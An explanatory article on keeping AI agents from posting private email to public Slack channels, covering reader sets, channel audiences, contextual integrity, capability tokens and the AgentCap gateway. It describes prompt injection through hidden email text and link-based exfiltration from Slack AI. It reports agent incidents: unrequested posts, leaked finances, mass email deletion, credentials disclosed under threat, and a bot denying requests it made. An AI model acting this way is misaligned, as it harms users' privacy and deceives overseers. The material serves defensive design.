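# Stopping an AI agent from posting private email to a public Slack channel without consent

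## How a private email ends up in a public channel

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, requesting actions from ordinary software and receiving the results as text until it has finished a task. Several companies now sell agents that manage a person's mail, calendar and workplace chat, and these agents usually have permission to read in one place and write in another. People address an email to a few named readers, while a channel in Slack, the workplace messaging service, can have hundreds. An agent with access to both can copy a private email into a public channel within seconds. Two branches of computer security that predate language models are relevant to this problem. Access control governs who may use a resource, and information-flow control governs where data may go after someone has properly read it.

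Suppose Ana's company has 120 people in its Slack workspace, all of them in the channel #general. Only Ana and her colleague Ben are in the private channel #cover, where they plan who covers for absent colleagues. One morning they both receive two emails. In Email A, Dana tells them about an upcoming medical leave. In Email B, Chen shares a list of free weeks. Ana's assistant, an AI agent, can read her mailbox and post to Slack in her name. Posting a summary of both emails in #cover would save Ana some typing and tell Ben nothing new, but posting it in #general would reveal Dana's medical leave to the whole company.

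### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most such assistants run on. For Ana, it goes as follows.

1. Ana types a request: read this morning's mail and post a plan for covering Dana's work in #cover. The program around the model passes on her request, together with the developer's general guidance and a description of the available tools, here `read_emails` and `send_message`.
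2. The model outputs a tool call, `read_emails(since="today")`. The model cannot open a mailbox. The program recognises the call and fetches the mail with Ana's credentials.
3. The program adds the text of emails A and B to the conversation history and gives the whole history back to the model. This text is the model's context, and the model has nothing else to go on.
4. The model outputs `send_message(channel="#cover", text="...")`. The program forwards the call, Slack confirms that Ana's account may post in #cover, and the message appears.
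5. The model outputs a closing reply to Ana, and the loop stops.

Before each pass, the program turns the history into a single string, so the model receives Ana's request and the words of anyone who has written to her in the same input. The model only outputs a call, and Costa and colleagues point out that the application is responsible for executing it or not. A check can therefore go inside step 4, after the model outputs the call and before the program forwards it to Slack.

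### Three routes to the same leak

One changed argument, `#general` in place of `#cover`, turns the useful post into a leak.

An outsider can cause the leak by emailing Ana. Suppose a third email looks like a supplier's newsletter but contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction for any assistant to copy Dana's latest message into #general. `read_emails` returns that instruction with everything else, and the model may follow it as though Ana had typed it. This is called prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user. Costa and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user wants a summary of her project emails and a malicious email instructs the agent to send the top message in her mailbox to an outside address. The attacker doesn't need a password, just a way to alter something the agent reads and, if he wants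 the data for himself, a way to see what the agent does next. Only colleagues can see #general, so an attacker who has messages posted there is probably an insider, or someone satisfied with causing embarrassment.

In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor showed a related attack on Slack's own assistant, Slack AI. Planted text could make the assistant answer a question about a stored key with a false error message and a link to "reauthenticate". The link's address contained the key, so clicking the link sent the key to the attacker's server. The developer Simon Willison stressed that the key was only an example and that the same method could steal other private details. Slack (2024) replied that the attack required an existing account in the same workspace and "very limited and specific circumstances". It patched the fault on the day the research appeared and reported no evidence of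 unauthorised access to customer data.

The same post can go wrong without an attacker. Ana types "let the team know how we're covering next month", meaning Ben, and the model enters #general as the channel. Costa and colleagues note that models misinterpret users and make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trustworthy, and that the consequences can match those of an attack. Models can also mix up names. *Personal AI agents are great*, a Wall Street Journal reporter's round-up of such mishaps in Mint, includes a birthday party for which Meta's Muse assistant merged two invited children with the same first name into one guest. Channels called #cover and #cover-all could cause the same kind of error.

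An agent may also post when nobody has asked it to. For example, Ana asks what Dana's absence means for the rota, and the assistant answers her but also posts the answer in #general. Something similar happened at Meta in March 2026, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. An engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer was partly wrong. Another employee acted on it, and for almost two hours engineers could access sensitive company and user data they were not permitted to view. The post itself exposed nothing, and Meta's spokesperson blamed the damage on the person who followed the advice. But if the agent's answer had drawn on private email, posting it would have been a breach in itself.

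### The Grok Bot incident of October 2026

In October 2026, an agent exposed its user's financial data, rather than email, to his colleagues. Shane Mac, chief executive of the startup XMTP Labs, used Grok Bot, an always-on agent from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Mint reports that he had given a bot called "Personal CFO" read-only access to his bank accounts and had linked a separate bot called "Chief of Staff" to his work Slack. An employee alerted him to a Slack message that showed his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project, and his recurring charges for Netflix and car insurance. Other executives could see the message for about two hours, according to Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, an Austrian article based on the German magazine t3n. Mac told his story to Business Insider on 9 October, according to МирТесен's *ИИ-агент слил финансовые данные своего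 пользователя*.

Accounts of the cause differ. In Mint's version, the agent misread a request and confused chat groups with similar names. Mac wrote in a follow-up post that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". In Heute's version, nobody requested the post, and the data passed between two agents. The finance bot had no access to Slack but could exchange messages with the bot that did, and the title "CFO" led that second bot to treat the executives' channel as a sensible place for the report. According to Heute, Mac wrote on X that the most frightening part was that nobody had prompted the bots to do this. Both versions could be partly right. The finance bot had a standing task to send Mac a monthly summary, and if the addressee was vague and a second bot delivered the summary, either description would fit. Neither account includes a log of the calls, which would settle the matter.

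It is also uncertain who could read the channel. t3n's *Kontostand und Ausgaben gepostet* (2026) calls it public, which in Slack would mean that ordinary members of the workspace could open it, but Heute calls it an executive channel. Mac believed he was keeping work and personal matters separate. Using separate bots may not be enough to do that. In VelvetShark's *grok bot after 67 real jobs*, a user of the product says his eight bots share one cloud computer, one browser and one set of logins. It is unclear whether Mac's bots were set up the same way. He disconnected his personal accounts after the leak, and the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

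### Why an instruction is not an access control

Adding a sentence to the assistant's standing instructions, such as "never share private mail", probably prevents some mistakes, but it is too crude because it also forbids the summary in #cover, which Ana wants. The larger problem is that the sentence is not an access control. An access control is a check by software outside the model, and its result does not depend on how the model handles a piece of text. If the model outputs `send_message` with #general despite the instruction, the program executes the call and Slack looks up Ana's account, but no software checks the instruction at either step. Costa and colleagues make the same objection to defences that train models to resist injection or filter their inputs and outputs, because these are probabilistic and give no guarantee.

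An agent can also lose an instruction when its context is compressed. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her real inbox was too big for the context, so the software compressed the history and lost her instruction to wait. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails before she could reach the computer and stop it.

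An agent may also follow other text over an instruction it still has. The British mathematician Hannah Fry staged a test in which her team told an OpenClaw agent to share nothing confidential with "George", whom Fry played from a second phone number. Highload's *Агент OpenClaw отримав кредитну картку* reports that George threatened to have the agent's memory wiped unless it disclosed everything, and that the agent then published its keys, logins and passwords on a public website. A single staged test can't establish a failure rate, but in this one a threat was enough to make the agent disclose its credentials.

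A user's refusals in the chat did not stop Grok Bot from trying to access company data. The security company NewCore, in *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), counted 31 requests by two bots over five days to services including Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar, all at times when nobody was talking to the bots. One owner had declined four offers of recurring check-ins in a single afternoon, and the bot had replied, "I'll stop offering recurring check-ins," as quoted in Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. The requests came the next morning anyway. According to SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d’un salarié*, the owner had refused routines that the bot proposed in the chat, but a separate feature on the vendor's servers started the background checks, and nothing typed in the chat switched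 that feature off.

A gateway, which is a program between the bots and the company's accounts, blocked all 31 requests. It held each one until the owner approved it by phone, and cancelled it if the owner did not respond within three minutes. NewCore sells the gateway and bases its detailed findings on two accounts, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often bots make such requests. The bot's vendor confirmed the behaviour and on 12 November added a setting to disable it, but the check-ins stay on by default and customers must find the setting themselves. All 31 requests were attempts to read, but the same connections would also have allowed posts to Slack, according to Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*. An agent's own account of a leak is poor evidence of what happened. When the owner asked, the bot denied having made any requests,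 probably because the background activity did not appear in the history available to the model.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered the underlying fault long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

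Hardy argues that the compiler went wrong because it had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's rights, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. He calls such a program a confused deputy. Ana's assistant becomes one when it follows the injected line in the newsletter. The sender has no right to read Dana's email or post in #general, but he names the channel and the assistant acts with Ana's rights, so Slack receives an ordinary request from an account that may post there. If the assistant misreads a request instead, no outsider is involved, so it is not quite Hardy's case, but the same broad authority makes the mistake harmful.

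Slack checks each request against an access list, a record of who may do what with a given resource. The request contains only the resource's name, and the system looks up whether the account behind the request is on the list. Hardy argues that such lists do not solve the problem, and he describes the obvious patches. The compiler could not simply refuse to write to files in its own directory, since some users had good reason to write there. Banning only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to extend the ban for each new one. Tymshare did add a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s. A list of forbidden channels in the assistant's instructions would probably grow in the same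 way.

His alternative is the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, the user gives it another for the debugging output, and the compiler must present one of them each time it writes. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't make the compiler write to it by typing its name. Ana's program could likewise give the assistant a capability for #cover alone when she asks for a post there. An email that mentions #general would then not enable the assistant to post there, because the channel's name carries no right to post.

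The parallel is only partial, because the compiler's programmer decides in code which capability to use for each output, while a language model chooses its next call based on everything in its context. An assistant that holds capabilities for both #cover and #general can therefore still use the wrong one after reading an injected instruction.

### Two proper permissions

Even a capability for the right channel does not restrict what the assistant posts there. Ana has good reason to let the assistant read her mailbox, since it cannot summarise her mail otherwise. She may also have good reason to let it post in #general, where she announces office closures. An administrator who reviewed either permission alone would approve it. The leak requires both permissions, and it passes both checks because Ana may read email A and may post in #general. No check compares the people in #general with the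 people entitled to read email A.

Mac's arrangement had the same gap. Read-only access to a bank account keeps a bot from moving money, but it does not keep the balances out of Slack if another permission gives the bot a way to send them there. In Highload's account, Brendan Maginnis, the chief executive of Sourcery AI, who took part in Fry's experiment, warns against combining private data, internet access and instructions from untrusted sources. An attacker needs roughly those three things, but an accidental leak requires only private data and somewhere to send it.

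Ana could withdraw the assistant's access to her mailbox or to Slack, but it needs both to write the summary for #cover. The system could instead check whether each post reveals private email before sending it, but the Slack call doesn't contain enough information for that check. Its `text` argument is a new string written by the model. "Dana is off for health reasons" could reveal what Dana wrote in email A without repeating any phrase from it. Costa and colleagues preserve the connection between the email and the post by attaching labels to data as it moves through the loop. For these labels to work, someone must first define who counts as a reader of email A and of #general.

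## Defining private, public and sending

Ana's assistant must not post private email in a public channel without consent. Software cannot apply this rule directly because ordinary emails have no field that records whether their contents are private, but it can compare two sets of people. An email's reader set contains everyone allowed to read it. A channel's audience contains everyone who can read what appears there, including people who may join later. The permitted-flow rule allows a post only if everyone in the audience is also in the reader set (audience ⊆ reader set). Costa and colleagues enforce essentially the same condition in FIDES, their prototype agent.

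Email A has the reader set {Dana, Ana, Ben}. The audience of #cover is {Ana, Ben}, so the assistant may post Dana's news there. The audience of #general is all 120 people in the workspace, 117 of whom never received the email, so the rule blocks the same post there. If a summary also draws on email B, its reader set is only the readers common to both emails, Ana and Ben, so the assistant may still post it in #cover.

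Costa and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme with only two labels, secret and public. It would keep email A out of #general, but it could not distinguish #cover from the finance team's private channel, because both would be labeled secret. Lists of people avoid this problem. Sometimes the program won't be able to determine whether a person belongs on a list. It should then leave them out of the reader set but count them in the audience, so that a mistake blocks a harmless post instead of allowing a leak.

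### Who may read an email

The reader set starts with the sender, everyone in the To and Cc lines, and the mailbox owner. For most messages, this is enough.

A mailing list's address does not show who its members are, so the program has to query the mail server for them. Unless later members can open an archive, it is safer to use the membership on the day the message was sent, because people who joined afterward did not receive it. If the server does not disclose the members, which is likely with another company's list, the program should count only the people it can identify.

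Forwarding is awkward because it shows a message to people the author did not choose. Suppose Ben forwards Dana's email A to Ana and Chen with a line of his own at the top. Chen has now read Dana's text, but Dana never agreed to that. If the program counted Chen as a reader of that text, every forward would widen the reader set. A stricter rule gives Ben's line the readers of the forward and leaves Dana's quoted text with its original readers. The program can apply this rule when Ana's mailbox holds the original for comparison. If the mailbox holds only the forward, anyone could have typed the quoted "From" and "To" lines, so the program may use them to remove readers but not to add any.

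Recipients usually can't see who else received a blind copy, so Ana's program will miss some readers, which is safe. The harder case is when Dana writes to Ben and blind-copies Ana. Both are allowed to read the message, so the rule permits a summary in #cover, but the post would reveal to Ben that Ana had a copy. The program should check with Ana before posting.

An attachment can have the same reader set as its email. A linked document has its own access list, and only people who are both on that list and in the email's reader set should count as its readers. A "confidential" mark on an email should only tighten the rule, for instance by requiring the sender's agreement to any exception. A missing mark doesn't show that an email can be shared, since Dana may not have thought to add one to email A. The mark is also weak evidence of secrecy in companies whose mail servers add it to every message.

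A program could instead use the content to decide what is private. Keyword matching, which blocks text containing words such as "medical" or "salary", is predictable and takes little compute. But Dana might write "I go in on the 4th and they want me at home for ten weeks", which contains neither word, and the filter would block a notice that the medical kit has moved to the second floor. A language model asked to classify the text would probably flag Dana's sentence. It could easily miss email B, because a list of free weeks looks like routine scheduling. If Chen has nothing planned after April because he is leaving, colleagues might guess that from the list, but the classifier lacks the information to detect it. An attacker can also write text to sway the classifier, and Costa and colleagues' objection to probabilistic filters applies.

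Reader sets also produce errors. The facilities manager might email Ana alone, "The kitchen is closed on Friday, please tell everyone." The reader set is the manager and Ana, so the rule blocks a post that the manager asked for. This error is fairly minor because Ana notices it and can correct it. The rule would fail more seriously if Dana accidentally sent email A to the all-staff list, because it would then allow the email in #general. A company could add a classifier to catch such cases, as long as the classifier cannot permit posts that the reader set forbids.

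### Who can read a channel

The audience of a public channel is every member of the workspace. According to Slack, any of them can find, view and join the channel, and its messages appear in their search results. Suppose an email about a possible office move has eight readers, and the same eight people are the only members of the public channel #office-move. The audience for a post there is all 120 workspace members. The rule blocks the post because 112 of them are not in the reader set. Checking only the channel's member list would wrongly allow it.

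Those 112 people don't have to join the channel to find the post. Slack's *search:read.public scope* describes a permission for AI apps that requires the person searching to belong to the workspace, but not to the channel. Slack says its own AI features use whatever the person asking can access at that moment, so a post in #office-move could appear in an answer to a colleague who had never heard of the channel.

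People who join the company later can also search old posts, unless someone or the workspace's retention settings have deleted them. The program should therefore record the audience as "all members of the workspace" rather than as 120 names. It must also record the readers of an all-staff email as a group. Otherwise it would block every announcement in #general, because future employees could read the post but would not be among the email's named readers.

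For a private channel, the program can count the current members as the audience and treat each later addition as a disclosure by the person who makes it. Only a member can add people, and messages appear in search results only for people in the channel. Ben could still add the finance team to #cover tomorrow, but counting everyone Ana or Ben could add would be less practical, because every private channel's audience would then include the whole workspace and the useful summary in #cover would be impossible.

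That person may forget about the older messages, though. When users convert a group direct message into a private channel, anyone they add later can see all the earlier messages and files, according to the University of Michigan's help page *Slack*. Workspace owners can also make a private channel public. Slack warns that the channel's files then become public and stay public even if someone makes the channel private again.

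Guests are people, such as contractors, whose accounts work only in certain channels. They can't browse or join public channels, according to Slack's *Join a channel*, but an administrator can add them. Adding two contractors as guests to #office-move would increase its audience from the 120 members to 122 people. Slack says ordinary members can add some guests to private channels, so the program has to fetch the member list of #cover each time it posts.

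Channels shared with other companies are the hardest to classify as public or private. Slack Connect lets up to 250 organisations share one channel, and according to Slack's developer documentation, all of them can read its history. Each company chooses whether the channel is public or private on its own side. In Slack's example, a magazine company shares a channel with a printing company. If the magazine company makes the channel public, any of its staff can search, read and join it, while the printing company can still limit its side to people it invites.

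Suppose Ana's company shared #cover with a payroll firm. Ana would see a private channel with a few members, but everyone at the payroll firm might be able to open it. Her program can fetch a list of the outsiders who have already joined but probably not of everyone who could join, so it should treat the audience as unknown and refuse to post. This is stricter than Slack's advice to ask for confirmation before sharing sensitive internal data with an outside partner. Both companies keep access to earlier posts after they stop sharing the channel.

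The program should get a channel's status from the fields `is_private`, `is_mpim` (a group direct message) and `is_ext_shared` (shared with another company). Slack warns developers not to make assumptions about names, which can differ between companies for the same channel. The first letter of a channel's ID is also unreliable because it can change from G to C as soon as someone starts sharing a private channel.

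### What counts as sending

A tool call counts as sending if it lets the audience learn information from the email in any form. Verbatim text is easy to detect with a simple string comparison. A summary must be readable only by people who are allowed to read the emails it draws on.

A single fact is harder to judge. Colleagues may need to know that "Dana is away until March", and the sentence omits the reason. A strict program treats it like any other text from email A and blocks it in #general. Costa and colleagues' work suggests a looser option. FIDES can record the type of data it is handling, so a company could allow yes-or-no answers and items from a fixed list while blocking free text. This limits how much information can leak, because a yes or no reveals at most one bit and a choice among twelve months reveals at most log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. It does not limit how sensitive that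 information is, since a yes-or-no answer to "Is Dana ill?" could still reveal something private.

Facts can also reveal more together than separately. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. Later, a man at a party mentions that he was the first person to confess to that priest. Anyone who heard both remarks can identify the murderer. At Ana's company, "away until March" could reveal almost as much to colleagues who know that nobody may take more than three weeks of holiday at once.

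A fact in a private email is often available elsewhere. If the company calendar already shows everyone that Dana is away until March, the assistant can take the date from there and post it in #general. The reader set belongs to the source the assistant used, so the same sentence can be allowed or blocked depending on where it came from.

Files can reach more people than messages can. Members can browse files from any public channel, and on paid plans any member can create an external link that lets people outside the workspace open such a file. According to Slack, only the uploader can revoke the link. If the assistant uploads a file with Ana's account, she has to notice the link and revoke it. In a private channel, only the uploader can create an external link.

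A link to a document can reveal private information even if the reader needs a login to open it. The address might end in `dana-medical-leave.pdf`, for instance, and Slack normally adds a preview of the page. Slack's *Unfurling links in messages* explains that some previews require the person posting the link to log in, but everyone in the channel then sees the result. The documentation is inconsistent about whether this also applies to links that apps post.

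Ordinary link previews create another risk, because Slack's servers fetch every address in a message to preview it. An injected instruction could make the model put Dana's news in a web address on the attacker's server, and Slack's fetch would send the news to the attacker even if nobody clicked the link. The 2024 attack on Slack AI needed a click. Slack advises developers to consider disabling previews for messages from a language model, by setting both `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false in each post. A workspace can also block previews from particular websites, according to Slack's *Manage link previews*.

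This definition does not cover everything colleagues could work out. After reading email A, the assistant might cancel a series of meetings with a notice in #general, and people could guess the reason even though the notice contains nothing from the email. Costa and colleagues deliberately exclude such indirect flows from their guarantee. Preventing these flows would mean forbidding nearly every publicly visible action once an agent had read something confidential.

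### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting, such as a workplace or a hospital. Ana can therefore discuss Dana's leave with Ben without violating Dana's privacy, if the norms of their workplace allow it. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, part of a guide for social researchers, gives the example of a doctor who shares a patient's records. Many people would not mind if another doctor received them but would object if a marketing company bought them.

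Nissenbaum argues that a norm of this kind has five parameters, and that no one can judge a flow until all five have values. The values for the summary of email A in #cover are as follows.

- The sender is Ana, who posts through her assistant.
- The recipient is Ben, in his role as the colleague who plans cover with her.
- The subject, meaning the person the information is about, is Dana.
- The type of information is the dates of a medical leave.
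- The transmission principle, meaning the condition on which the information moves, is that Dana told them in confidence so that they could arrange cover.

A change to one parameter can make a proper post improper, or the reverse. Posting in #general changes the recipients, and adding a diagnosis changes the type of information. But if Dana asks Ana to announce her dates to everyone, the transmission principle changes and the post in #general becomes proper. The kitchen closure concerns nobody's personal affairs, but it is similar because the manager wrote to Ana alone on the understanding that she would pass the message on. Consent is only one transmission principle. Nissenbaum also lists notice and legal requirements, and she accepts that health officials trying to stop a disease spreading may sometimes receive medical information against a patient's wishes. As evidence for the theory,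 she cites two large survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people's privacy expectations depended on all five parameters.

The permitted-flow rule uses only part of this theory. Email headers supply the sender and recipients, but no standard field records whom a message is about or the condition on which it was sent. Nissenbaum accepts such shortcuts where the setting is narrow enough to fix the missing values. In an app for friends, for example, the subject's consent could be the condition for every flow. Ana's program in effect treats every email as meant only for its addressees, which seems a sensible default for workplace mail.

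That default can also be too permissive. If Ana posts Dana's medical details in #cover so that she and Ben can discuss whether to promote Dana, the rule allows it because the readers are the same, even though the purpose is improper. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding a parameter to the theory for how information is used, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that it needs one.

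Existing norms may also be unfair. Managers at Ana's company might routinely discuss sick leave openly, and Nissenbaum concedes that customs can reflect the interests of powerful people. She would therefore test a norm against the interests of those affected, wider ethical values and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear exposure, for example, may lie to their doctors or stay away. Employees who see Dana's medical leave in #general might similarly stop telling their managers why they need time off, which would make cover harder to plan. This is a good argument against the custom, but the company has to weigh it because a program can't.

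In the online glossary *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider distinguish flows that conform to a norm, flows that breach one, and flows that no norm covers. Software can return three similar results. It allows a post if the audience fits within the reader set, denies it if the audience does not, and asks a person when someone may know a relevant fact that the headers don't show. The parallel is loose, because they treat a breach as a reason for further evaluation. A denial need not be final either, because someone with the authority can grant an exception. Slack's *Governance and trust* recommends approval before an agent sends anything, but that would interrupt Ana even for the summary in #cover.

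The decisions below assume that the workspace has no guests and that nobody has yet granted an exception.

| Flow | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of emails A and B in #cover | Allow | The audience is Ana and Ben, who received both emails. |
| The same summary in #general | Deny | The audience is 120 people, and only Ana and Ben received both emails. |
| "Dana is away until March", taken from email A, in #general | Deny | A single fact keeps the email's readers, and 117 people are not among them. |
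| The same sentence, taken from the company calendar, in #general | Allow | Everyone in the audience can already read the source. |
| Email about the office move in #office-move | Deny | The channel's eight members received it, but all 120 people can read the channel. |
| Kitchen closure, sent to Ana alone with "please tell everyone", in #general | Ask | The text invites the post, but software can't tell a genuine request from one that an attacker wrote. |
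| Dana's email to Ben, with a blind copy to Ana, summarised in #cover | Ask | Ben may read it, but the post would reveal that Ana has a copy. |
| Email B in #cover after the company shares the channel with a payroll firm | Deny | Outsiders can read the channel, and the program can't list everyone who could join. |

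## Giving the agent narrower permissions

An assistant with no permission to post in #general can't reveal Dana's leave there, whatever it reads or misunderstands. A company can therefore give the assistant only the permissions its current task needs, which prevents some leaks before any reader set is compared with any audience. To handle Ana's request for a cover plan, her assistant needs to read a few emails and post once in #cover, but it has permission all day to read her whole mailbox and post in every channel she can.

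### How a capability system works

*Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) explains how a computer could run many users' programs at once, letting them share memory and other objects while protecting each computation from the rest. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, the two MIT researchers introduced the word "capability" in 1966 and used the idea to handle sharing, protection and naming together. In a capability system, the operating system keeps a list of capabilities for each running program. The program can select an entry from its list but cannot forge a new one.

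Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two Unix commands for copying a file to show why it matters that a capability both names a resource and gives access to it. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two file names to `cp`. Since the user could type any names, `cp` must be able to open every file the user can open. `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the shell opens both files first and passes `cat` the two open connections, so `cat` needs no access to anything else.

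The assistant's `send_message(channel="#cover", text="...")` works like `cp`. The model passes the channel as a name, so the program needs permission to post in every channel the model might enter. To work like `cat`, the program would look up #cover when Ana makes her request and give the model a tool, `post_to_cover(text="...")`, with no channel argument for the model to get wrong.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for rights that a program exercises without selecting them, and compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. Hardy's compiler had ambient authority, and so does Ana's assistant, which can post to Slack without indicating which of her rights it is using. Miller and colleagues concede that a program that must select a capability for each action can still go wrong if it tries every capability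 it has until one works.

Access lists also tend to identify people rather than individual runs of a program, so Slack can't distinguish between two sessions of the assistant that both use Ana's account. A capability can belong to a single session, so the session that plans cover could have one for #cover, while the session that announces office closures has one for #general.

A program can delegate a capability by passing it to another program. In the systems that Miller and colleagues favour, it also needs a capability for reaching the recipient, so unconnected programs can't exchange permissions. A program can also pass on a weaker version of a capability, which is called attenuation. For example, Ana's program might have the right to post in all her channels but give a session only the right to post in #cover until 09:10.

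Taking a capability back is harder, because the recipient already has it. Miller and Shapiro describe Redell's 1974 solution, in which the owner hands over a capability for a small forwarding program that relays requests to the real resource. When the owner turns off the forwarder, the recipient's capability stops working, and so does every copy the recipient passed on. Ana could stop her assistant this way, though a message already in #general would stay there until somebody deleted it. An expiry time has a similar effect without anyone having to remember to revoke access.

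### A token for one post

For Ana's request, the program could issue the following token.

```
{
  "session": "ana-assistant-0417",
  "action": "post_message",
  "channel": "C07COVER",
  "content": "text_only",
  "issued": "09:00",
  "expires": "09:10",
  "uses": 1
}
```

The issuer digitally signs the token, so any later change makes it invalid. The token contains the channel's ID (invented for this example) because channel names are unreliable. A gateway between the assistant and Slack checks the token and posts with Ana's Slack credentials, which the model never receives. To enforce "text only", the gateway refuses files and turns off link previews.

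Enforcing the one-use limit requires a record outside the token, since a copy looks the same as the original. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that updates a ledger to mark a permission as used before executing the call, so two simultaneous attempts can't both succeed. In 400 test runs on code repositories, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised calls getting through, though the agent safely completed only 231 of the tasks. The drawback of marking the permission as used first is that if the connection to Slack then fails, the program may be unable to determine whether the message appeared. The paper leaves that problem out of scope.

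Macaroons, a token format that Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014, let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting the issuer. The issuer starts with a secret key K and an identifier for the permission, say "post as Ana". It computes a first signature, s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier). HMAC is a function that turns a key and a text into a short code, which nobody can feasibly produce without the key. Each restriction, or caveat, then uses the previous signature as its key:

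- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "channel = C07COVER")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "content = text only")
- s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time < 09:10")

The assistant receives the identifier, the three caveats and s₃. It can add a fourth caveat by computing s₄ from s₃, for example before it passes the token to a helper agent. It can't remove the time limit, because that would require s₂, which it can't feasibly compute from s₃. The gateway has K, so it can recompute the chain and check that each caveat holds. Limiting the token to one use would still require a ledger.

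Gmail and Slack use OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to an account without revealing their password. The user approves a list of scopes, which are broad categories of access. Gmail's `gmail.readonly` lets an app read the whole mailbox, and Slack's `chat:write` lets it post messages. Neither scope can be limited to a single channel, ten minutes or a set number of uses, and an app can usually keep its access until the user withdraws it.

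Scopes are still useful as a coarse control, since an app without `chat:write` can't use its Slack token to post an ordinary message. But unless a service offers credentials tied to one channel, the narrow token works only at the company's own gateway. The gateway still has the broad OAuth token, and anyone who breaks into it could do anything that token allows.

### AgentCap: a token for each call

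Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a gateway of this kind for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. MCP has rules for OAuth access to a server, but they don't cover the purpose of an individual call or the source of its arguments. In AgentCap, the model proposes a call and picks a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine, which is ordinary software with rules that the company wrote in advance, then checks seven conditions. For a post in #cover, it would check that:

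1. it has not already cut the assistant off for suspicious behaviour;
2. posting is in its catalogue of known permissions;
3. the protected arguments, here the channel, do not come only from untrusted text;
4. the policy allows posting for the stated purpose, such as "plan cover";
5. the assistant's trust score is high enough;
6. the assistant already has any token that the policy requires first, such as one for reading the calendar;
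7. the new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others in the same session.

If all seven hold, the engine signs a token that records the agent, session, action, resource, purpose, expiry time and number of calls allowed. In a sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer. The agent presents the token with its call. The gateway forwards the call only if the signature is valid, the token has not expired or been revoked, calls remain, and the agent, action and resource match those in the token.

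The stated purpose is weak evidence because the model supplies it, and a model following an injected instruction can state an acceptable purpose. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use it only to stop a token issued for one purpose from being used for another. The check on arguments is more useful because the engine refuses the token if #general appears in the newsletter's hidden text but not in Ana's request. But if Ana also asks for an office closure notice in #general, the channel appears in her request, and a post there with Dana's news would pass the same check. The paper is less clear about what happens when the model guesses a channel without any source.

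Each refusal or other anomaly multiplies the trust score by 0.7, while each normal result closes one percent of the gap between the score and 1. From the default of 0.8, three anomalies in a row reduce the score to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its permission to write after the second and all its permissions after the third. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, so a single refusal would block them until the agent had produced 79 normal results in a row. With the same numbers for Slack, one wrong channel name could stop Ana's assistant from posting for days.

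An agent can delegate its token to a helper in the same session. The helper's token covers the same action and resource, can't allow more calls or expire later, and must allow fewer further delegations. So an agent with a token for all of Ana's channels couldn't give a helper one for #cover alone, although the holder of a macaroon could. The policy engine would have to issue the narrower token.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 tasks with attacks, covering banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 tasks with attacks. The researchers ran the same tasks and attacks once with AgentCap and once without it. Attack success is the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's action.

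| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 65.37% |

Without any attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each check adds less than 0.2 milliseconds. In Progent, the model writes a policy for each task. With GPT-4o, Progent completed only 59.64% of AgentDojo's attacked tasks because its policies often blocked harmless arguments that the model had not anticipated.

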